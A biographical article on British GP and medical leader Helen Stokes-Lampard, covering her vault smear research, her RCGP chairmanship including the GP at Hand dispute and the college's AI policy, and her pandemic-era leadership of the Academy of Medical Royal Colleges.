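# Helen Stokes-Lampard: from general practice to medical leadership and AI advice

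## Medical training, the Lichfield practice and research at Birmingham

Professor Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard is a British family doctor and medical academic. She chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) from 2016 to 2019 and the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges (AoMRC), the umbrella body for the colleges of the medical specialties, from 2020 to 2023. In 2023 she joined the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a UK government unit that evaluated risks from the most capable AI models. Since November 2024 she has been national chief medical officer of Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public health services. The University of Birmingham's staff page, *Professor Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard*, has the fullest dated list of her posts, though it contains some errors.

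### How British general practice works

A general practitioner (GP) is the doctor most patients in the UK see first. GPs treat what they can and refer the rest to specialists, which is how many patients reach hospital care in the National Health Service (NHS). After medical school and their first hospital jobs, doctors train for about three more years to become GPs. They spend part of that time as GP registrars, seeing patients in a practice under a trainer's supervision.

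Most practices belong to the GPs who run them. These GPs, called partners or principals, hold a contract with the NHS to look after a list of registered patients. The most common kind is the General Medical Services contract. Its largest payment is a yearly sum for each patient on the list, which the NHS adjusts for age and other signs of need. The practice gets no more of this money for a patient who comes ten times a year than for a similar patient who never comes. The practice pays its nurses, receptionists and salaried GPs out of its income, and the partners keep what is left.

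Partners also carry the losses. RCGP's *GP Partnership Principles* (2025) lists unlimited personal liability among the barriers to partnership, and 55% of the college's members said in 2024 that less financial risk would make the role more attractive.

A medical royal college is the professional body that sets a specialty's training standards, awards its higher qualifications and argues its case to government. The doctors' union, the British Medical Association, negotiates GPs' contracts. The RCGP is the largest of the colleges and had more than 52,000 members by 2017, according to *Prof Helen Stokes-Lampard*, a speaker profile from the Society for Academic Primary Care.

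### From gynaecology to general practice

Stokes-Lampard went to a comprehensive school in South Wales and at first did not think she was "bright enough" for medicine, she told Campbell (2017) in *Profile*, an interview for the doctors' indemnity organisation MDDUS. After disappointing A-levels, she won a place at St George's Hospital Medical School in London on her second attempt, according to Soft Skills for Hard Times' *Helen Stokes Lampard, Chair RCGP*, a blogger's notes on a live interview. She was president of the students' union there and qualified in 1996.

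For the next few years she worked in obstetrics and gynaecology, intending to specialise in gynaecological cancer. In *Retraining as a GP*, a piece for an NHS recruitment site, she writes that she "enjoyed it for a few years" and then changed direction, but she gives no reason for leaving. Most of the piece is about general practice. She says that she likes "to sort things", and that a partner who sees a problem in the practice can get it fixed quickly. She calls general practice a team sport, and says that because colleagues handle the simpler clinical problems, the GP sees the cases where physical, psychological and social troubles are tangled together.

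In her interview with Campbell, Stokes-Lampard gave the missing reason for her move to general practice. Obstetrics and gynaecology had more trainees than it could promote, and she was "a bit stuck at a certain training level". She wanted to teach and do research as well as see patients, and planned to move into public health, but learned that she needed some experience as a GP to do so. She asked for advice from Steve Field, a GP who later chaired the RCGP, and he encouraged her to apply for an academic GP job. Within months, she said, she realised she had "come home". The recruitment piece was meant to persuade hospital doctors to retrain, which may be why it leaves out her blocked career. The 2017 account, in which general practice began as a step towards public health, is less tidy but probably more accurate.

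The academic job split her time between GP training in inner-city Birmingham and research at the university, which employed her from August 2000. She finished training in 2002 and passed the RCGP's membership examination with merit the same year. GP registrars across the country elected her as their observer on the college's council for 2001 to 2003. She received her doctorate eight years after finishing training, so the blogger's notes are wrong that she earned it first and joined the training scheme because of it.

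### The Lichfield practice

Stokes-Lampard became a part-time partner in Lichfield, Staffordshire, in 2002 and stayed until she left for New Zealand in late 2024, a span of 22 years, though the University of Birmingham counts 23. Some profiles place her at the Cloisters Medical Practice and others at the Westgate Practice, and both are right for different years. RCGP's *Kia Ora! A postcard from New Zealand* (2025), an interview with her, has "the Cloisters (later Westgate)", and the regulator's files support this.

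The Cloisters opened in April 2002, the year she joined. When inspectors visited in February 2015, it had about 8,700 patients, four partners and four salaried GPs, and it shared the Greenhill Health Centre with another GP practice. The Care Quality Commission's *Cloisters Medical Practice* (2015) rated it good on every count. The inspectors singled out its service for people living on houseboats and barges, who could register as permanent or temporary patients. They also told the practice to train all its staff in infection control. Patients reported that it was not always easy to get an appointment with a particular GP. The covering letter came from Steve Field, by then the chief inspector of general practice.

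Two years later the practice was struggling to find partners and could not bid for new work because it was considered too small. "Our practice is merging to survive," she told Campbell in an interview of 27 November 2017. On 12 December the Care Quality Commission archived its registration. OpenPrescribing's *Cloisters Medical Pract. (Closed)* records that the practice's NHS code lasted until 31 January 2019. The merger therefore probably took effect around the end of 2017, with the old code remaining for administrative reasons.

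According to the Care Quality Commission's *The Westgate Practice Inspection report* (2019), the merged Westgate practice had around 28,800 patients by October 2019, more than three times the Cloisters list, with ten partners, twelve salaried GPs and a branch in the village of Shenstone. It also trained GP registrars, which the Cloisters had only hoped to do. Inspectors had found Westgate in breach of the rules on infection control a year earlier, but it had corrected this by the 2019 visit, and they rated it good throughout.

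Stokes-Lampard cited her partnership when critics inside the profession complained that the college's officers were not "grassroots GPs". In 2016 she told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, "I'm a partner; I do a 14-hour day in my practice." By 2017, as chair, she was there one day a week, which gave her little exposure to the daily load of a full-time GP. But a partner's share of the risk does not shrink with her clinic hours, and she had watched her own practice fail to recruit. Many younger doctors were declining to take on that risk. Andrew Goddard, then president of the Royal College of Physicians, suggested to her in the college's *Colleges in conversation*, from 2019, that more and more GPs seemed to want salaried posts, and that owning equity and helping to run the business sounded "rather daunting".

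From 2010 to 2016 she also mentored West Midlands doctors whose health, conduct or performance had put their careers at risk, known in the health service as "doctors in difficulty". The regional training body and the RCGP's Midland Faculty supported the scheme. According to SAPC, she stopped when she became chair, but Policy Connect's profile *Prof. Helen Stokes-Lampard, FRCGP*, which dates from her time as chair, describes her as still mentoring.

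### Posts at the University of Birmingham

She worked at the university throughout her time at the practice. She joined its primary care department in 2000 and took a master's degree in primary care research methods in 2003. An author note to the book version of her thesis describes her as an academic clinical lecturer and as clinical director of MidReC, a research network of general practices. She was also clinical director of the university's primary care trials unit until July 2012, and ran the programme for academic GP trainees, having once been one herself. At some point she was interim head of the department.

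Her main job, though, was heading undergraduate primary care teaching, which made her responsible for what Birmingham's medical students learned about general practice. She held that post until September 2016, two months before she took over at the RCGP, where she had already been national treasurer for four years.

It is unclear when she became Professor of GP Education. Pulse called her "Dr" in 2016 and the SAPC conference called her "Professor" in July 2017, while Policy Connect listed her as both a professor and a senior lecturer on the same page. The university released her for both of her national chairmanships, so she was on secondment for about six of her last eight years on its staff. She left its employment in November 2024 and has been an honorary professor since.

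Most of her publications concern women's health, and nearly all the research she led herself was about one test. She also co-authored studies of how women notice the symptoms of ovarian cancer, a trial of exercise as a treatment for menopausal hot flushes, and a large trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2015, of a website that encouraged handwashing.

### The vault smear

About one in five women in the UK has a hysterectomy, an operation to remove the womb. In over 98% of cases the surgeon also removes the cervix, the neck of the womb. The top of the vagina then forms a closed pouch called the vault. In a vault smear, or vault cytology test, a laboratory examines cells from the vault for returning cervical cancer or new abnormal growth in the vagina. Ordinary cervical screening usually stops after the operation because there is no longer a cervix.

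Which women should have a vault smear test after a hysterectomy depends largely on whether the laboratory finds cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) in the tissue the surgeon removed. CIN is a change in the surface cells of the cervix that can develop into cancer. *Variation in NHS utilisation of vault smear tests in women post-hysterectomy* (Stokes-Lampard, Macleod and Wilson, 2008), the published plan for Stokes-Lampard's doctoral research, sets out the national guidelines of the time. In these guidelines, "routine recall" means the regular invitations sent to women whose earlier results were normal.

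| Finding at hysterectomy | Vault tests under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| No CIN, at least ten years on routine recall | None |
| No CIN, less than ten years on routine recall | One at six months; stop if negative |
| CIN, completely removed | At 6 and 18 months; stop if both are negative |
| CIN, removal incomplete or uncertain | Same follow-up as if the cervix were still there |

The evidence behind these rules was weak. For *Vaginal vault smears after hysterectomy for reasons other than malignancy* (2006), Stokes-Lampard, Wilson and colleagues searched eight databases and found 441 references, of which 19 were usable. The better studies covered 11,659 hysterectomies and included only one report of vaginal cancer after an operation for CIN. The reviewers concluded that the test's value was "largely unproven".

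The people taking the smears also did not know the rules well. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 424 GPs and practice nurses in South Birmingham for *Vaginal vault smears* (2005), and only 11% correctly answered a question based on the guidelines. The test was performed least often by those who knew the most about it.

Stokes-Lampard's PhD examined which women were having hysterectomies, which of them had vault smears afterwards, and whether the testing followed the guidelines. Nobody had measured this across a whole population. She included every woman in the West Midlands, a region of more than five million people, who had the operation in the year from April 2002. She used each woman's NHS number to link three sets of existing records: hospital admissions for the operation, the screening database for smears before and after it, and laboratory reports on the removed tissue. The plan was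 to remove identifying details once the records were matched. The linkage needed permission from ten database controllers and 17 hospitals, as well as national ethics approval.

Stokes-Lampard's doctoral thesis, *Variation in NHS utilisation of vault cytology post-hysterectomy*, is dated 2010 in the university's thesis archive and on its staff page, though some profiles date the doctorate to 2009. In it, she identified 6,141 women who had had a hysterectomy, with a median age of 48. The disease was benign in 82.9% of them, while 11.6% had cancer and 3% had cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN). After the operation, 1,016 women (16.5%) had at least one vault cytology test, and only 2.9% of the tests were abnormal.

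The women with CIN were the ones who clearly should have been tested, but only 63% were, and fewer than a tenth of those were tested on the schedule the guidelines recommended. On these percentages, roughly 184 women in the region had CIN, about 116 of them had any test, and perhaps a dozen had the tests on schedule. Those 116 were only about one in nine of all the women tested. Some of the others also needed testing because they had cancer or too short a screening history to skip it. Still, much of the testing went to women with little to gain from it, while women with a clear reason for it were missed. Younger and less deprived women were more likely to be tested, even though hysterectomy patients as a group were more deprived than the general population. Stokes-Lampard judged few such differences large enough to matter clinically.

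She concluded that the guidelines identified the right women but that doctors and nurses were not applying them properly. She proposed ending the test in GP surgeries and leaving it to hospitals, and she expected that cutting inappropriate tests would "swiftly lead to savings". The study does not estimate how many tests were unnecessary. Routine records of this kind show that a smear took place but not why it was ordered, and bleeding or another symptom might have justified it.

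Stokes-Lampard has since made a larger claim for this work, calling herself "a world expert in a screening test we no longer do" in the recruitment piece and saying her research showed the smears were so poor that they "were removed from the national screening programme". Practice did change as she recommended. According to West Suffolk Hospital's *Smear tests after hysterectomy* (2024), a leaflet for patients and GPs, vault sampling is not part of routine screening and the treating gynaecologist is responsible for follow-up. But GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, still lists a vault test at six months for women without CIN who were not on routine recall.

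Stokes-Lampard herself says that her research caused the change, but there is some reason for caution. Stokes-Lampard, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Vaginal vault cytology tests*, counted 8,457 vault tests at Birmingham Women's Hospital over the ten years to March 2005. The yearly number fell steadily throughout that period, before any of these studies were published.

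## Chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, 2016–2019

### From treasurer to chair

Stokes-Lampard rose through the RCGP in financial roles. She was treasurer of its Midland Faculty before she became national honorary treasurer in 2012, the first woman in the post, according to Pulse. The job covered the college's premises, IT and staff as well as its money. She dealt with a staffing restructure early on, and later defended the cost of the college's exams when trainees complained.

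In 2016 the college's council elected her chair over Tim Ballard, Sunil Gupta and Martin Marshall. Pulse had tipped her as a dark horse the year before, according to its article *Dr Helen Stokes-Lampard elected next RCGP chair*. She took over from Maureen Baker that November, and Marshall succeeded her three years later.

Most medical royal colleges are led by a president. The RCGP's president is ceremonial, and the chair of council provides "the political and professional leadership", according to RCGP's *College announces new President*. But the chair cannot negotiate GPs' contracts, which is the British Medical Association's job, and she needs the council's support on policy. In 2018 the council opposed Brexit and called for a "People's Vote" without specifying the question. Stokes-Lampard told the Royal College of Physicians that this put her in "a difficult position", because she had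 to take the message to ministers and some of her members had voted to leave. She told Pulse in 2017 that she was trying to represent 52,000 GPs with "52,001 views" while keeping the respect of the politicians she needed to see.

Pulse (2017) counted 1,000 mentions of Stokes-Lampard in the national media in her first year as chair. It called her a "media natural" but thought she had not yet done much to increase the support that general practice received.

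### Funding and workload

That support depended largely on the GP Forward View, NHS England's 2016 rescue plan for general practice. It promised an extra £2.4 billion a year by 2020, 5,000 more GPs and 5,000 other staff. Under Baker, the college had welcomed it as the most significant announcement for GPs since the 1960s. Stokes-Lampard agreed, but added that a promise was "quite different" from delivery. In her first request to the council, she asked for permission to check whether the plan was being delivered. Of the 12 first-year commitments that the college could identify, it rated three green, six amber and three red. By August 2018 the college was calling for "an urgent overhaul" of the plan (RCGP, 2018).

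Her main demand was that general practice receive 11% of the NHS budget, a figure she had already used as treasurer. By her account, its share was 8.3% around the time she took over. In October 2018 she said that reaching 11% would take £2.5 billion a year on top of the Forward View, or £14.5 billion a year in total for England by 2021, and would restore the share of 2005. In April 2019 a state scheme began covering GPs and their teams against negligence claims, as one had for hospitals since 1990. When the Royal College of Physicians asked her that year what she was proudest of, she named this scheme and gains in the NHS's Long Term Plan, but did not mention the 11%.

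She also wanted to extend the standard consultation from ten minutes to 15, with 12 as the next step. Andrew Goddard, the physicians' president, objected that this would presumably take 50% more staff. She replied that she could deal with four or five problems in 15 minutes, compared with two or three in ten, so patients would come back less often. On those figures, longer consultations would let a doctor deal with slightly more problems per hour, but only if each patient had several.

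### Loneliness and "Enid"

At the college's conference in Liverpool on 12 October 2017, Stokes-Lampard told members about Enid, an 84-year-old widow who kept visiting the surgery because she was lonely and wanted to talk. Management in Practice reported her as saying that loneliness was "akin to a chronic long-term condition" in its effect on patients. Guidelines told GPs to discuss weight and exercise with lonely patients and prescribe more medication, but Pulse quoted her as saying they needed "someone to listen to them and to find purpose in life".

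The speech was also partly about workload. She said GPs could not "fix all of society's problems" and asked the UK's four governments to cut red tape so that doctors had time to listen. One Stratford-upon-Avon practice had brought in a project manager to match isolated older patients with local activities, and said that these patients' GP appointments fell by a third. Management in Practice gave no comparison group for that figure. If the practice chose patients who were attending unusually often, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

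The Campaign to End Loneliness backed her in *Loneliness 'as bad for health as a chronic long-term condition'*. In 2018 the college published plans on loneliness for all four nations. In the English plan, it promised training materials for GPs and asked for a national public health campaign (RCGP, 2018). Stokes-Lampard, by then working with the government's minister for loneliness, credited Enid's story with much of this. The speech surely helped, but charities were already campaigning on the subject. Her interest in social prescribing, or referring patients to non-medical support, led to a national post after her term as chair.

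### The future of partnership

Her most awkward dispute with her own members was over whether GPs should keep owning their practices. In April 2017 a House of Lords committee concluded that the small-business model of general practice was "no longer fit for purpose" and that the government should look at employing GPs directly. The committee supported this by quoting Stokes-Lampard, who had told it that she personally loved the partnership model but knew it was "not likely to be fit for the long-term future".

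A GP partner writing in Pulse was "extremely disappointed" and saw no evidence that a salaried service was better for patients or doctors. The partner argued that salaried GPs in partnerships had guaranteed minimum terms, which larger employers did not have to offer, and that small local practices were good at trying new things if properly funded. The partner also complained that the college had never debated the matter with its members before its chair gave evidence.

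Stokes-Lampard replied that the college "has never said that partnership is 'unfit for purpose'", although the complaint was about her rather than the college. Later in 2017 she told Pulse that she had said something to the Lords along the lines of the current model being "not fit for purpose in its current context", because new doctors were not becoming partners and practices could not fill the vacancies. This is close to what she had seemed to deny. Her remark is best read as a forecast about recruitment, and her own practice in Lichfield was struggling to find partners that year.

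By 2019 she was making a stronger case for partnership, telling the Royal College of Physicians that it was "the most efficient way of delivering care". Where practices had handed back their contracts, as seven in Brighton had, the NHS had to put GPs on salaries, and a normal GP's day was expensive at hospital rates. She said younger GPs were saying "not yet" to partnership rather than "not ever". The model has outlasted the Lords report, and in July 2026 a health minister told the Commons that the government was "absolutely committed" to it (Hansard, *General Practice Partnership Model*, 2026).

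### The dispute over GP at Hand

GP at Hand opened to patients across London in November 2017. Babylon, a private company, supplied the app and the financial backing, and an NHS practice in Fulham held the contract. Patients could usually get a video consultation within two hours, and could see a doctor in person at one of several clinics. To join, they had to leave their own practice, and the yearly payment for each of them moved to the Fulham practice. NHS rules already let any practice register people from outside its area, so the Fulham practice could recruit commuters from across the capital.

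Stokes-Lampard objected at once. She granted that the app might help "younger, healthier commuters" avoid long waits, but warned of a "twin-track approach" in which patients were being "cherry-picked". She also said the scheme was luring GPs away from other practices. Pulse's *Online GP provider makes push for patients to switch from their practices* printed Babylon's list of people the service might exclude, including pregnant women, frail older people and people with dementia. Stokes-Lampard told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*NHS patients can switch to online-only GP surgery*, 2017) that such patients were "the essence of general practice" but were "not eligible".

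Babylon called this "completely incorrect". It said its doctors would assess each patient and sometimes recommend other care, as any practice might. Babylon was narrowly right, because according to NHS England's *GP at Hand*, the practice's website advised people with complex needs to seek advice before registering but did not bar them. A frail patient who read the list would probably still have stayed away. NHS England and the local NHS commissioners reviewed the list in September 2018, and it was to be removed from the site.

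The argument over money was harder to settle. Critics said that practices rely on payments for patients who seldom visit, because that money covers the cost of those who visit often. Babylon replied, in Pulse's *GP at Hand is threatening general practice across the UK*, that this criticism showed "a failure to understand the basics". The NHS paid under £35 a year for a man aged 15 to 44 and over £190 for a patient over 85, so a practice lost little income when young men left and kept the larger payments for its older patients.

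The formula corrects for age but does much less to distinguish healthy patients from sick ones within an age group. Suppose a practice has 1,000 men aged 15 to 44 and receives £35 for each. Of these, 800 are healthy and consult once a year, while 200 have long-term illnesses and consult six times. Then 400 of the healthy men join an app.

| Illustrative figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Registered men | 1,000 | 600 |
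| Yearly income | £35,000 | £21,000 |
| Consultations | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Income per consultation | £17.50 | £13.13 |

Income falls by 40% and work by only 20%, so the practice has a quarter less money for each consultation. Rent and reception costs, which hardly change, would make this worse.

Around the middle of 2018, when GP at Hand had over 30,000 patients, Stokes-Lampard surprised people by praising it. She told a conference at the King's Fund, a health think tank, that it had "phenomenal technology" and looked after its GPs well, and that there was "a lot we have to learn from". In the same talk she repeated the charge of cherry-picking. She thought the NHS needed both to spread the technology through all of general practice, "so it destroys the business model", and to "tear up" the way it paid practices. Babylon welcomed her "supportive comments". She then explained, in Pulse's *NHS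 has 'a lot to learn' from 'phenomenal' Babylon model*, that she did not want GP at Hand itself rolled out across the country.

Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018 and told the Commons that month that Babylon was his GP, as Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2018) records. On 12 September he said in a newspaper interview that he wanted the service "available to all, not based on their postcode". At Babylon's headquarters the same day, he said he wanted rules under which "loads of companies" could do the same, Pulse reported, and he argued that the app helped even people who never used it by "taking pressure off the NHS".

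In her letter to him of 20 September, Stokes-Lampard (2018) welcomed quicker access for some patients but disputed nearly everything else. She wrote that practices left with the sicker patients would be under more pressure because the payment formula had only "a partial correction built in". Nobody had independently evaluated the service's safety. Until the NHS had overhauled its funding model, she wanted no further expansion without "a robust risk assessment".

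Hancock replied on 2 October at a Conservative Party conference event. He pointed out that almost all GP practices are private companies, so "this isn't a public-private ...". He blamed "how the old rules operated" and said "we need to change those rules", according to Pulse's *Hancock defends GP at Hand endorsement*. He was right about ownership, but her letter had been about who could join and where the money went. He partly agreed with her about the rules, but he wanted to change them as the service expanded, and she wanted them changed first.

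Two days later she opened the college's conference in Glasgow with a speech on the "tech tsunami", which RCGP (2018) released in full. She said it was "utter nonsense" to call GPs "technophobic dinosaurs", since they had been the first part of the NHS to computerise their records. She called Babylon's technology "quite impressive" but said the college was still waiting for assurance that it was safe. She also said some companies had answered professional criticism with legal letters. Her angriest passage was about ordinary office software. When her own practice merged, its supplier offered only two dates for joining the computer systems, and three long-serving staff resigned because of the rush that followed.

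Babylon's chief medical officer, Mobasher Butt, said in The Independent's *'Tech tsunami' putting NHS services at risk, GP leaders warn* that the real divide was between companies willing to challenge "existing medical hierarchies" and "those with vested interests". Stokes-Lampard did have an interest, as a partner in a practice about 15 miles from Birmingham, where Babylon hoped to open next. But NHS England, which had no practice to protect, took a similar view of the money. It had already accepted in 2018 that payments must change to avoid "an unjustifiable redistribution of practice income", Pulse reported.

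The official evaluation, by the research company Ipsos Mori, came out on 24 May 2019. According to Patel (2019), in *Global sum 'may not work well' for GP at Hand model*, it found high satisfaction with the service but few older patients or patients with complex needs, and suggested a different funding model for online providers. The evaluators wrote that patients with complex needs brought costs that GP at Hand "is not incurring", as quoted in Digital Health's *Funding model for GP at Hand 'not appropriate', Ipsos Mori review finds*. The Health Foundation, a research charity, saw signs of good care in the findings, but for a population "very unrepresentative" of general practice. That summer NHS England's *Digital-first Primary Care* (2019) proposed new rules, including one that would limit the premium for newly registered patients to those who stayed for a set time.

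Babylon went public in New York in 2021 and collapsed in 2023, when the American company eMed bought its UK business out of administration. The Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that it had no plans for an independent review of its work with Babylon.

### Was she against the technology?

Stokes-Lampard's complaint about registration and payment hardly changed between November 2017 and October 2018, and she repeated it in the same talk in which she called the app phenomenal. She never objected to video consultations as such, and in Glasgow she asked for online consulting in every practice by 2022.

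She was less consistent on safety. In mid-2018 she suggested that the NHS might "totally adopt that technology", but by September she was citing the lack of any evaluation as a reason to halt its spread. She clarified that she had meant new technology in general, not GP at Hand, but this does not fully resolve the inconsistency, because a rival app would also have needed testing. In her letter, she also pointed out that local commissioners had blocked the service's expansion outside London on safety grounds. NHS England described the concern in Birmingham as one about access to local screening and immunisation programmes for patients registered with a London practice, so even this safety problem came largely from the registration rules rather than the app. NHS England withdrew its objection once it had found a solution.

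### What the college published on AI and technology

The college began work on AI in February 2018, before the quarrel with Hancock, and published the resulting briefing for GPs, *Artificial Intelligence and Primary Care*, in January 2019. The briefing is college policy, not a statement of Stokes-Lampard's own views, and its definition of AI is broader than the one she had implied in Glasgow, where she said that the NHS could have "genuine AI, not just fancy algorithms and Bayesian reasoners". The college counted any software capable of making decisions as AI, including simple yes-or-no rules and Bayesian chatbots, which ask about symptoms and move the likelier illnesses up a list.

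The college expected AI to bring its first gains in administration, and said the technology was no "silver bullet". Its concerns included biased data, doctors' liability for software errors, and companies building products from NHS data. It also asked how a regulator should approve a system that keeps learning after its trial ends. It wrote that Babylon's triage chatbot processes a patient's words but misses the pauses and hesitations a person would hear on the telephone, and that nobody had evaluated it against human triage. The college was more favourable to Ada, a rival symptom checker whose makers it had consulted, and reported encouraging pilots but gave no figures.

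The RCGP's technology manifesto of April 2019, *All Systems GP*, was closer to her Glasgow speech and repeated one line almost word for word, calling for technology that "does not line the pockets of private investors at the expense of the NHS". The priority was "getting the basics right first". The college wanted modern, digitally equipped premises, IT systems that could exchange data, and a shared electronic patient record. It also asked for an assessment of each new technology's impact on a range of practices, including those in the most deprived areas. The college estimated that up to 80% of practices might be using outdated systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech manifesto calls on health secretary to 'get basics right'*. Stokes-Lampard said computers should not "crash while issuing a prescription". Hancock attended the launch and on the same day announced fibre broadband for every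 hospital and GP practice.

RCGP's *Fit for the Future*, the digital roadmap of November 2019, added deadlines: data-sharing systems in all practices by the end of 2022, a shared patient record in 2022, and high-speed broadband everywhere by 2023. The college also wanted common standards for evaluating new products and GP training that covered video consulting. In its survey, 85% of GPs held telephone consultations, but only 16% used online symptom checkers for patients and 3% offered consultations by Skype. The share who said technology costs were helping to make their practice unsustainable had risen from 13% in 2016 to 28%. Stokes-Lampard had led the wider "vision" for general practice on which the roadmap was based. In the summer of 2019, she told the Royal College of Physicians that she found it "frustrating" that much of the follow-up would be signed off under Marshall.

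## Chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and later national posts

### Leading the colleges

Stokes-Lampard succeeded Carrie MacEwen as chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges on 22 July 2020, eight months after leaving the RCGP. The Academy's members had elected her by ballot for a three-year term, according to its *Next Academy Chair*.

Unlike the RCGP, whose members are individual GPs, the AoMRC is made up of colleges and faculties. By 2022 it had 24 members, representing over 220,000 doctors. The members' presidents sit on its council, which decides policy, along with representatives of patients, trainees and some other grades of doctor. Henderson (2024), its chief executive until March 2023, explains in *Witness Statement of Alastair Henderson* that the AoMRC speaks on matters that affect several specialties and gives no clinical opinion on any one of them. It takes up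 a single specialty's concern only if that college asks and the others agree.

The AoMRC sometimes made no public statement because of these rules. Early in the pandemic, there were fears that doctors were deciding not to resuscitate whole groups of patients without consulting them or their families. The colleges agreed that doctors must make such decisions for each patient individually, but none asked the AoMRC for a statement, and it did not make one.

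At the RCGP, Stokes-Lampard had campaigned for general practice's share of the budget. That would have been hard to do as chair of the AoMRC, because most of the presidents on its council represented other specialties. The AoMRC also preferred to work behind the scenes, and she later called the ability to be "quietly influential" a "precious commodity".

The day after taking over, Stokes-Lampard used *Letter from the Chair* to set out her priorities for the bodies the AoMRC worked with. She wanted doctors trained for "the NHS of the future, not the NHS of the past", and expected "challenging conversations" about budgets and staffing. She also hoped to unite several campaigns against treatments of little value under the name "Rethinking medicine". Her doctoral research had been about a test of little value.

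Henderson gives 28 June 2023 as the end of Stokes-Lampard's term as chair. The Academy announced that her successor, Jeanette Dickson, a former president of the Royal College of Radiologists, would start on 6 July.

### The pandemic

By the time Stokes-Lampard took over the AoMRC, college presidents were regularly meeting the people running the medical response, including NHS England's medical director and, every fortnight, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. Civil servants and NHS bodies sent draft guidance to the AoMRC, which collected the colleges' comments, often at very short notice. In her first months as chair, the AoMRC gathered views on masks in GP surgeries, self-isolation rules and "virtual wards", which let hospital staff monitor patients at home.

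The Academy's public statements during her term mostly urged people to follow the rules and get vaccinated. Its clearest disagreement with ministers came in July 2021, when the government was planning to end most Covid restrictions in England on the 19th. In *The COVID-19 pandemic is not over*, dated 9 July, the colleges wrote that there was "little doubt that things will get worse before they get better". Vaccination was keeping admissions and deaths well below earlier levels, but both were rising. Patients who had stayed away were also coming back, some of them sicker because of the delay. The colleges compared the pressure to "the worst of a bad winter in July".

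Stokes-Lampard was blunter on the radio, saying she had become "profoundly concerned" about the idea of removing all restrictions and that it would be "dangerous" to think people could abandon every precaution, according to BBC News' *Covid to get worse before it gets better, doctors warn*. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, argued that waiting was also risky, because England might then have to reopen when the virus "has an edge" or delay until the next year. Anthony Harnden, deputy chair of the committee that advised the government on vaccines, found the rise in infections "worrying" but thought summer was a better time to reopen, provided people "carry on behaving responsibly".

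The colleges asked people to keep wearing masks in crowded indoor spaces after the law stopped requiring it, and expected hospitals and surgeries to keep their own precautions. They did not ask for a delay, so the disagreement was narrower than it sounded. Johnson's case for reopening in summer did not address their request, and Harnden was relying on the same voluntary caution. Whitty cited the statement at a Downing Street briefing on 12 July, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Academy of Medical Royal Colleges publishes statement on lifting of COVID-19 restrictions* (2021). The restrictions ended on 19 July as planned.

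The AoMRC's former chief executive, Alastair Henderson, rather than Stokes-Lampard, gave its written evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. He made his first statement, *Witness Statement of Alastair Henderson* (Henderson, 2023), in April 2023 and signed a second, on healthcare, in January 2024. All the member colleges approved the second statement, so it is a collective account and does not show whether or how Stokes-Lampard's own views differed.

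It is fairly favourable to the government. Henderson wrote that ministers and officials had generally consulted the AoMRC properly and had made decisions in good faith, and that NHS services had not collapsed. But he criticised ministers for treating the number of Covid tests as "an end in itself", and thought the ban on hospital visitors had been too inflexible. He also complained that the four UK governments had sometimes seemed to differ "for the sake of difference", which made it harder for doctors to give patients clear advice.

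### "Fixing the NHS"

The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges was more outspoken than usual in its September 2022 report, *Fixing the NHS*. In the foreword, Stokes-Lampard wrote that the colleges had "no option but to speak out loudly and clearly" and feared that many NHS services were "no longer safe". She gave the example of an 87-year-old man who broke seven ribs and his pelvis in a fall. He lay outdoors for 15 hours waiting for an ambulance, under a makeshift tent his family had put up to keep off the rain. She warned that the public and the profession could come to accept such things as normal.

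The colleges blamed a shortage of staff above all. England had over 1,500 fewer full-time-equivalent GPs than five years earlier, although the government had promised 5,000 more by 2020. Stokes-Lampard had pressed ministers on that promise throughout her years at the RCGP. More than half of the consultant physician posts advertised in England and Wales the previous year had gone unfilled. In June 2022 more than 22,000 emergency patients in England waited at least 12 hours for a bed after doctors had decided to admit them. Part of the cause lay outside the hospitals. In January over 12,000 patients were well enough to leave but still on the wards, many because social care had no room for them.

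The colleges named ten areas for reform, including staffing, social care, buildings, prevention and computer systems. They said parts of the NHS were in a "digital and technological stone age", with many hospitals still using paper records. The RCGP had made a similar complaint under Stokes-Lampard in 2019.

They were more cautious about remote care, which the pandemic had made routine. One of their cases was a 17-year-old who died after months of telephone and online consultations about his mental health, without seeing anyone in person. The coroner thought a face-to-face appointment would have helped but could not say whether it would have saved him. Henderson told the inquiry that the shift to remote consultations was hugely beneficial, but that doctors can miss non-verbal cues on the telephone. He wanted doctor and patient to choose the type of appointment together, and called the attacks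 on GPs over the issue "uninformed and unfair".

Stokes-Lampard called for honesty about how far the present NHS falls short of the one people want, and about which of the two the country can pay for. But the report has an obvious weakness, because the colleges did not give a total cost for their ten reforms or say which could wait. She was more specific in the press, where she suggested closing smaller hospitals, bringing back Covid volunteers and accepting that routine dentistry could not be free for everyone, according to a summary of The Times' *Doctors warn Truss over NHS ‘fantasy’* (2022). None of these suggestions is among the report's ten headings, and hospital closures in particular would have been difficult for a body that works by consensus.

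The report appeared on 21 September. The same day, the president of the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow called it "the starkest warning yet" in the *College Statement on AoMRC ‘Fixing the NHS’ Report* (2022). The next day the health secretary, Thérèse Coffey, presented her own plan to the Commons. Her opening statement, recorded in Hansard's *Health and Social Care Update* (2022), did not mention the AoMRC but addressed many of the same problems. She announced £500 million to get patients out of hospital and into social care, more staff to answer emergency calls, and changes to the pension rules that were driving senior doctors to retire. She also said that everyone who needed a GP appointment should get one within two weeks.

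Coffey defended the government's record by citing record funding and record numbers of doctors and nurses. The colleges had already countered that, while there might be a record number of doctors, there was also "a record number of people who need help". Jeremy Hunt, a former Conservative health secretary who then chaired the Commons health committee, welcomed the pension changes but asked Coffey to reconsider the two-week target. He said that GPs already had 72 targets and that the NHS needed more doctors rather than a 73rd target. He wanted the forthcoming workforce plan to include hard numbers for the next 10, 15 and 20 years, which was close to the AoMRC's own position.

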